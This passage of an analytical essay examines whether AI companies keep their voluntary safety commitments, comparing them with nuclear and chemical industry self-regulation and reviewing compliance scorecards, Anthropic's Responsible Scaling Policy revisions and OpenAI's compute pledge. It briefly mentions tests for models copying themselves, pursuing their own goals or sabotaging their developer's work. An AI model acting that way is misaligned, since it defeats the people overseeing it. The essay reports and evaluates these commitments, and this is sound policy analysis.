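American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It assesses its members' plants, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice given an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox describe, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also had few members, and regulation limited the economic competition between them.

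The evidence for INPO's success comes from Rees's detailed study of one industry, which, unlike the chemical studies, did not compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which makes the programme's effect hard to isolate.

Responsible Care initially lacked inspection, but from 2005 it required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. An auditor who checks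 whether a company follows its procedures may still pass a factory that pollutes heavily, especially if the company set its own targets.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to the programme. Members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, but non-members improved faster.

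King later listed three features of effective programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). They use pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and they give members a forum in which to revise the rules. The chemical and climate studies suggest that the first matters most. Outsiders could measure chemical pollution, and auditors eventually visited the plants, but a member that polluted still lost little. By contrast, nuclear operators risked a shutdown, and chemical companies that had accidents damaged their own plants.

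### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so the industry looks more like nuclear power than chemicals. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common interest to bear more than their share of the cost. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and their legal duties are recent. The small number of companies also makes their pledges harder to study. King and Lenox could compare members with more than 1,300 companies outside the programme, but most of the leading American AI developers signed the White House commitments on the first day, leaving few others to compare them with.

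AI commitments also change faster than climate targets. Jiang and colleagues could follow a climate target for years because a tonne of carbon was the same unit in 2015 and 2020. Anthropic has rewritten its policy repeatedly since 2023, and the tests used to decide whether a model counts as dangerous change as models improve. By the time enough AI commitments have come due to study, companies may no longer be making them.

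The harms that AI companies pledge to prevent are also harder to count. Chemical plants have enough accidents in an ordinary year for a researcher to detect a reduction. AI safety frameworks mainly concern rare catastrophes, so a careless company could have a clean record for years. Researchers can check whether an AI company ran a test or published a report, but those steps may not reduce harm. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, followed a long list of procedures without cutting pollution faster than their competitors.

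ExxonMobil disputed that its product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies warn publicly that theirs is. ExxonMobil's history is therefore a poor reason to assume that AI executives privately expect worse from AI in general than they say in public. It is more relevant when a company assures the public that a particular model is safe to release, because that assurance protects a product from restriction, as ExxonMobil's public doubts about the danger did.

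## Studies that score companies against their commitments

People who score AI companies rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish, because for most of their safety work the companies file nothing like the pollution reports that American factories must submit. Wang and colleagues used this material to assess whether 16 companies had kept their commitments to the White House. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines it with press reports and a survey to grade how safely nine companies operate in general.

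### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House commitments describe what companies should do but not how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording, and wrote a criterion for passing each one. The commitment on public reporting, for example, became seven indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it met the criterion, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

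Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of a company with an indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 pairings, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each said yes to half the questions at random would agree about half the time. The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic, so the order of the leading companies could easily have been different.

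Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025, and 53% in an earlier version. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), but it had signed the commitments only about five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each passed two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each passed one. The earlier version also contains an average of 23%, which comes from tables that give Palantir full marks because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as a zero brings the average back to 17%.

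The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap reflects existing differences between the companies more than any effect of signing.

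### From a promise to a score

An employee who copies a model's weights can give the whole model to a competitor or a foreign government. In its text, the White House therefore asks companies to set up a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues score companies only on whether they have such a programme for their models or AI services. They leave out "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because an outsider could hardly judge either.

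Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. The scorers accepted one of Anthropic's policies as evidence that it had kept a different promise. They had no way to look at the programme itself.

The scorers gave OpenAI zero and noted that they had found no evidence, though they cited a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The title suggests that OpenAI was at least recruiting for something of this kind, but the study's rules gave no credit for outside reporting. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also got zero, even though all three sell related security services. At least one of them probably used such tools on its own staff, but none had clearly said that it did so for its AI models.

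Fourteen companies failed this indicator, but some of them may well have had an insider-threat programme. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish evidence of compliance. They also had a legitimate reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so could help a thief. Jiang and colleagues could check many dropped climate targets against disclosed emissions, but outsiders have no comparable figures for insider threats.

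### Points for very little

Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies whose main models produced no sound or images, since those companies had nothing to watermark. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, though excluding those four indicators would lower its score only from 80% to 77%. The effect is larger for lower-scoring companies such as Inflection, which got four of its 11 points this way.

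All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which companies have good commercial reasons to do anyway. They also all passed the one on joining a forum for safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Indicators that every company passes raise the average but don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

Companies could earn some points with only modest steps. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research by developing its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy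 rather than research.

The seven indicators on public reporting are sounder because they measure whether companies published what they had promised to publish. Most of the others use publication as a proxy for what the company does, so a company with a good communications team could raise its score considerably without changing how it builds models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute released the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. It covers 37 indicators in six domains and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios. Seven outside reviewers graded the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The table gives the overall grades and two of the domain grades.

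| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

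These grades measure companies against what the reviewers consider adequate, not against what each company promised. A company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. Anthropic's C+ therefore doesn't measure how many of its commitments it kept.

Some of the changes since December are also hard to interpret. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's apparent decline may mean very little, because its July score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the report gives it a C+. By contrast, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and it had also stopped answering the survey.

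*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December edition for the Future of Life Institute. The institute went further in the July edition, concluding that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It wrote that this divergence made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

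That conclusion is broader than the evidence given for it. A reassuring message from a chief executive isn't a commitment, and lobbying against a law may be consistent with every safety promise a company has made. The Index also doesn't count how many of their commitments the three companies kept. Its closest comparisons of words with conduct are on narrower matters, such as whistleblowing, where reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

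The domain grades suggest that an outsider can infer little about how a company's products behave from the existence of a safety framework alone. If frameworks were a good guide to conduct, companies that publish them should get better grades for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and reported incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit that pattern. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, got a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI, which have published one. This evidence is weak because there are only nine companies and the frameworks mainly concern catastrophes.

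### How far to trust the graders

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues gave their lowest scores in a closely related area, so they counted as failure the same kind of nondisclosure that the institute left ungraded.

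Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism that a rival with the same practice could avoid by saying nothing. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Index advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier.

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give most weight to a company's incidents and another to its benchmark results. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed on a C+ or were far apart. Wang and colleagues used cruder yes-or-no scores, but they published a reason for each one, so readers can challenge any score they disagree with.

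The Index's publisher campaigns on AI risk and, as Axios points out, its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share many of its concerns. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said when the Index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Some of the indicators reflect this outlook. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company has completed the institute's survey.

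The panel's concern about catastrophe probably affects the level of the grades more than the companies' ranking. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Averaging only the other five domains raises Anthropic to about a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but the top four companies stay in the same order. The reviewers' views may also have influenced the grades in those five domains, which this calculation can't detect.

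Mistral, which finished last, objected that the Index penalises open-source efforts. It told Axios that because its models are open-weight, customers can download and run them, decide how to adapt them, and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independently scrutinised open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

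The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very difficult once anyone can download the model. The White House study has the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave Meta zero for protecting model weights and assessed it on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had released publicly. The commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so the zero is hard to interpret.

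But openness doesn't explain all of Mistral's result. A developer of open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, as Meta did while it was releasing Llama models, and Mistral had promised to publish one.

### Counting the frameworks promised in Seoul

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit is unusually easy to check because each signatory had to publish a specific kind of document by a set date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tracker, lists 20 signatories, four more than originally signed.

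| Status in METR's tracker | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had not published one | 7 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Published something else | 2 | IBM, Samsung |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Another version of METR's tracker, apparently a later one, leaves Nvidia off the list of organisations without a framework but still names six.

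The deadline for publishing a framework was the summit in France in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published one in mid-2026. These are very clear breaches because the promise was specific, it had a deadline and anyone could look for the document. Neither company needed to give up a product or delay a model to comply, although writing a framework takes staff time and gives critics something to quote.

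A count of documents doesn't measure their quality, and METR states that listing a framework doesn't mean endorsing its substance. METR's list of 11 included xAI's framework, which was then only a draft. The Index's reviewers later judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected crossing one to a decision about releasing the model. A reader still couldn't use the framework to predict what xAI would do with a dangerous model.

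### Using a score to predict conduct

Four companies appear in both the White House study and the Index. Wang and colleagues ranked them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from first to last. The order in the Index is the same except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. This agreement across 18 months and two quite different methods suggests that the scores measure something fairly stable. But both projects draw heavily on documents that the companies publish, so the scores may reflect little more than how readily the companies publish.

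A company's habit of disclosure is still useful to know about. A company that has regularly published system cards and answered surveys will probably continue to do so, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice when it breaks a promise. If a company stops answering surveys while its leading competitors respond, outsiders have some reason for concern.

The scores are a much weaker guide to whether companies will keep promises that require major sacrifices. The White House commitments did not include pausing, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether a company would stop training a dangerous model. The three highest scorers in that study are all among the companies that the Index criticises for weakening their pause commitments. Low scorers did not necessarily behave better, since a company that never pledged to pause had no pledge to weaken.

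Companies may also learn to improve their grades without becoming much safer. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Those discussions could lead to better practice or just to better documentation. The Future of Life Institute itself advises each company on how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would be hard to follow, such as reversing a retreat from a pause commitment. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is much easier, so even careless companies can do it.

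Neither project reports testing whether its scores predict later conduct. Wang and colleagues released all 480 of their scores, so other researchers could compare them with what the same companies did in 2025 and 2026. But the scores cover only 16 companies, many of which never had to choose between safety and a major product, so such a test could detect only a strong relationship.

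## Promises to hold back and to test, compared with what followed

A score counts a promise to publish a report about as much as a promise to stop training. Companies have made few promises to stop, delay or test, so outsiders can check each one separately. They can compare the original wording with the later wording, and the dates of both versions with the company's model releases.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

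In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had stricter rules on security and use than the one below. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" or delay releasing models if it became able to build them faster than it could meet those rules.

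The policy also set out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model failed a test and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

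In 2023, Anthropic did not accept competition as a reason to loosen its safety restrictions. It could foresee a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger, because a rival's catastrophic risk did not make its own acceptable.

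In October 2024, Anthropic made its promise depend on what rivals did. GovAI points out that the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and as late as May 2025 Anthropic introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

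Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead, as described earlier. The second is when every competitor that has a comparable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic will match those competitors' overall level of protection and delay its models until it does. According to GovAI, the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could loosen if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind.

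Anthropic also reversed the principle in the 2023 footnote. It can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

### The reasons for version 3.0 and the objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not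 possible".

Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes.

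These reasons aren't equally good excuses for a change. Anthropic learned about the trouble with its tests by trying to apply them, and it could fairly say that governments had disappointed it. But it already knew in 2023 that rivals might be less careful, and it wrote that this would be no excuse.

According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so burdensome. The argument is candid, but if the burden of a safeguard can influence what Anthropic finds in its own tests, readers have reason to be careful with its Risk Reports too.

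Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies, which he hoped would become a floor for regulation. Anthropic had presented the pause commitment differently to outsiders in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. There it called the commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. Karnofsky has also described the commitment as implied. Version 1.0 does use the word "implies", but it also includes the sentence "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures".

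Some of the sharpest criticism appeared in the comments on Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky concedes in the essay that people easily got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Another objection was that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic answered a similar complaint in 2025 by saying that it can't change the policy at will, because the board has to approve every change. That requirement is real, but it protects outsiders only if the board would sometimes reject a change.

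On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced on its Responsible Scaling Policy updates page (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation.

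Anthropic was not yet required to pause when it loosened its rule. The old rule required an argument before it required a halt, and on the day of the change Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. But Anthropic made the change when its next few models seemed likely to reach the threshold. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026) notes that the new version also appeared on the day news broke of pressure from the US Defense Secretary over military use of Claude. That timing is weaker evidence, since a comprehensive rewrite takes longer than a day and the policy covers different matters.

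Anthropic has kept adjusting the definition that its remaining promises to delay depend on. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company says the idea has been hard to define precisely, which is believable. The July wording also means AI could do much of Anthropic's research without triggering either promise to delay.

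### What happened when ASL-3 arrived

Anthropic faced one real test of the old policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. These included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, as well as classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but it explained in *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) that the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure was necessary.

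Anthropic's decision to apply the ASL-3 safeguards is good evidence that it will keep a promise even when doing so is a burden. It could have argued that the case for ASL-3 was unproven and released the model under the old rules. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, so the promise may have changed what the company did, though only Anthropic can know. The decision doesn't show that Anthropic would keep a far more burdensome promise. Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and it gave the fear that later levels would cost more as a reason for rewriting the policy.

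Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 left out all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee with the right access from stealing the weights. Anthropic reasoned that weapons-related misuse was more likely to come from many people tricking the model into answering than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

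Anthropic published its reasoning, which is plausible, but it could have made the same argument months earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the wider standard at the time. The change did no harm if it would have, but otherwise editing the footnote let Anthropic avoid either a delay or a breach.

Anthropic had dropped a related promise that March. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4, and tests for early warning signs of it, before training an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without those definitions. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later said it had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the detailed warning-sign tests were still missing.

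In the policy's changelog, Anthropic stated that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In the summary on its updates page, which more people probably read, it didn't mention dropping that commitment but announced a new one, to reconsider its thresholds at each upgrade.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about some small failures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area weren't designed to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these lapses, so the disclosure counts in the company's favour. But in the same update Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months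 to six and dropped the sixfold margin. It argued that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably.

### A promise with no agreed text

Some of the people who felt misled by version 3.0 believed that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay said they had raised this with many employees, who disputed that Anthropic had made such a promise and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the explicit commitment to hold the company to. Another wrote that early investors had believed Dario Amodei when he told them Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

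Both accounts are recollections, and neither commenter quotes a written promise, so nobody can show whether Anthropic broke one or kept it. The argument for version 3.0 makes the company's current position clear. Anthropic believes it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind, so it intends to stay close to the front. Anyone who joined or invested expecting the opposite was wrong about what it would do, whatever Amodei said.

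### Clauses about competitors at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

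Suppose OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in biology rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4 if it judged that most of the extra danger already existed. Any other company with a similar clause could do the same, so the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI must stay above the rival, which limits the fall but doesn't prevent it. But OpenAI cannot use the clause merely because a rival is getting close, as Anthropic could under its 2024 footnote, and it must tell the public when it uses the clause.

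In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further development or deployment on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without safeguards. In February 2025 it added that some of its measures were recommendations for the whole industry, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic made much the same distinction a year later.

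Meta's framework of the same month committed the company to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk. The Future of Life Institute accuses Meta and three other companies of weakening their pause commitments, but its summary of its findings does not quote the clauses. The institute advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore those commitments, while its advice to Meta and OpenAI does not mention them. The charge against Meta is therefore the hardest of the four to assess.

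Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates OpenAI's position, because its clause applies only if lowering the safeguards would add little to the total risk. The claim is more accurate for Anthropic, which allows itself to proceed when it considers the risk across the industry high, provided it explains why.

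### Reports that came late

Testing promises are easier to check than promises to pause, because a model's release date is public. Google had promised the White House that it would report on each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, which Obsolete described as light on details. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available.

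Google published the card before general availability, earlier than its own explanation required, but members of the public had already been using the model for weeks. A safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use a model, and a company can label almost any early release "experimental". The White House text didn't make clear whether such a release counts, so this is a disputed breach.

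Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised to finish it within three months. It missed the May deadline and published the final version in August. xAI also released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one about six weeks later. That delay did not break the White House commitment on reporting, because xAI had never signed it.

Both companies were more prompt that November, publishing model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 at about the time of release. Public criticism may have helped, and a card takes little work once a company has run the tests, so this is weak evidence about whether companies will keep harder promises.

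### The cases side by side

| Promise | Made | What happened | Outcome | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Anthropic made it depend on rivals in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026 | Revision | A footnote in 2024; a full public explanation in 2026 |
| Anthropic: test every three months | September 2023 | One round finished three days late; Anthropic then doubled the interval | Breach, then revision | Anthropic disclosed it in October 2024 |
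| Anthropic: define ASL-4 and its warning signs before training an ASL-3 model | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in March 2025, before releasing Opus 4 | Revision | In the changelog, but not in the web summary |
| Anthropic: protect ASL-3 models from most insiders | By October 2024 | Anthropic narrowed it eight days before applying the standard | Revision | Public, described as minor |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards to models that need them | September 2023 | Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 in May 2025 | Kept, under the narrowed standard | Not needed |
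| Anthropic: report on sabotage risk for models clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Kept | Not needed |
| OpenAI: release nothing above "medium" risk | December 2023 | OpenAI allowed High models with safeguards, and added the competitor clause, in April 2025 | Revision | Published with the new framework |
| Google DeepMind: hold back, or take other steps, if safeguards aren't ready | May 2024 | It made adoption of its framework partly dependent on others in February 2025 | Revision | Published in the new text |
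| Google: report on significant new models | July 2023 | The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks late | Disputed breach | Google called the release experimental |
| xAI: finish its framework within three months | February 2025 | xAI published it in August 2025 | Breach | None by the deadline |

Anthropic fills more than half of the table partly because it has made more specific promises and keeps a changelog, so these rows can't show which company is least reliable. The breaches all involve something due at a particular time, such as a test, a model card or a finished framework. With promises to pause, the companies in these cases changed the wording rather than breaking the promises while they were in force.

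A company can more easily avoid breaking a promise to pause than a promise with a deadline, because the pause applies only once the company declares that a model has crossed a line. Before declaring this, the company can move the line or weaken the required response. The absence of broken pause commitments up to early 2026 is therefore very weak evidence that companies would have paused. Some companies did stop work later that year, which is better evidence.

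### What an open revision is worth

GovAI argues that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the last because it considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company won't follow. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a newsletter essay that otherwise criticizes the change, agrees that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

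That is a fair comparison of a company's options once it has decided not to pause, but revising a promise openly is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems. A sincere company that has come to think its promise unwise will do it, and a cynical company that never meant to keep the promise probably will too, because publishing a revision with reasons harms it far less than being caught in a breach.

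When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept its existing safeguards and committed to regular Risk Reports, which give critics new material. A purely cynical company would have been less inclined to commit to such reports. But most of Anthropic's major changes to its rules on stopping have loosened them, and two came shortly before the old rule might have caused problems for the company.

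People who relied on the promise are in a worse position. One critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. In what appears to be Karnofsky's reply, he said there was probably some truth in such claims, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. He added that he would never have agreed that the policies would change only in their details. But Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or slightly modifying its tests, so people had reason to plan around that.

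When a company openly revises a promise, it helps people who can still act on the change. A legislator who held off because companies had promised restraint can introduce a bill, and a customer can change supplier. An employee who joined in 2023 because of Anthropic's pause commitment can resign, but has already spent more than two years improving the company's models.

Even people who can act on a change get no time to prepare. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and the policy still requires the company only to publish a change by its effective date. A rule requiring six months' notice before any safeguard is loosened would give employees and governments a chance to respond. It would also be more informative than most promises in the table, because a company that expected to drop its safeguards quickly would be reluctant to make it.

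## Promises about resources, ownership, military use and regulation

A promise to pause applies only after a model crosses some threshold. AI companies have made other promises that took effect immediately, about how much computing power they would give to safety research, who would control the companies, and whether militaries could use their models. They have also told governments that they want to be regulated. Outsiders can compare these statements with what the companies did next without waiting for a dangerous model.

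### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the problem and said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work.

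Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, Leike after disagreeing with management about OpenAI's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research had become increasingly hard to do. OpenAI disbanded the team later that month and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

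*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) is based on accounts from about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said it had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI never began to carry out the promise. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike had made the same basic complaint under his own name.

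That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what share of its compute was going to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work throughout the company. Altman repeated this in a post quoted by NDTV.

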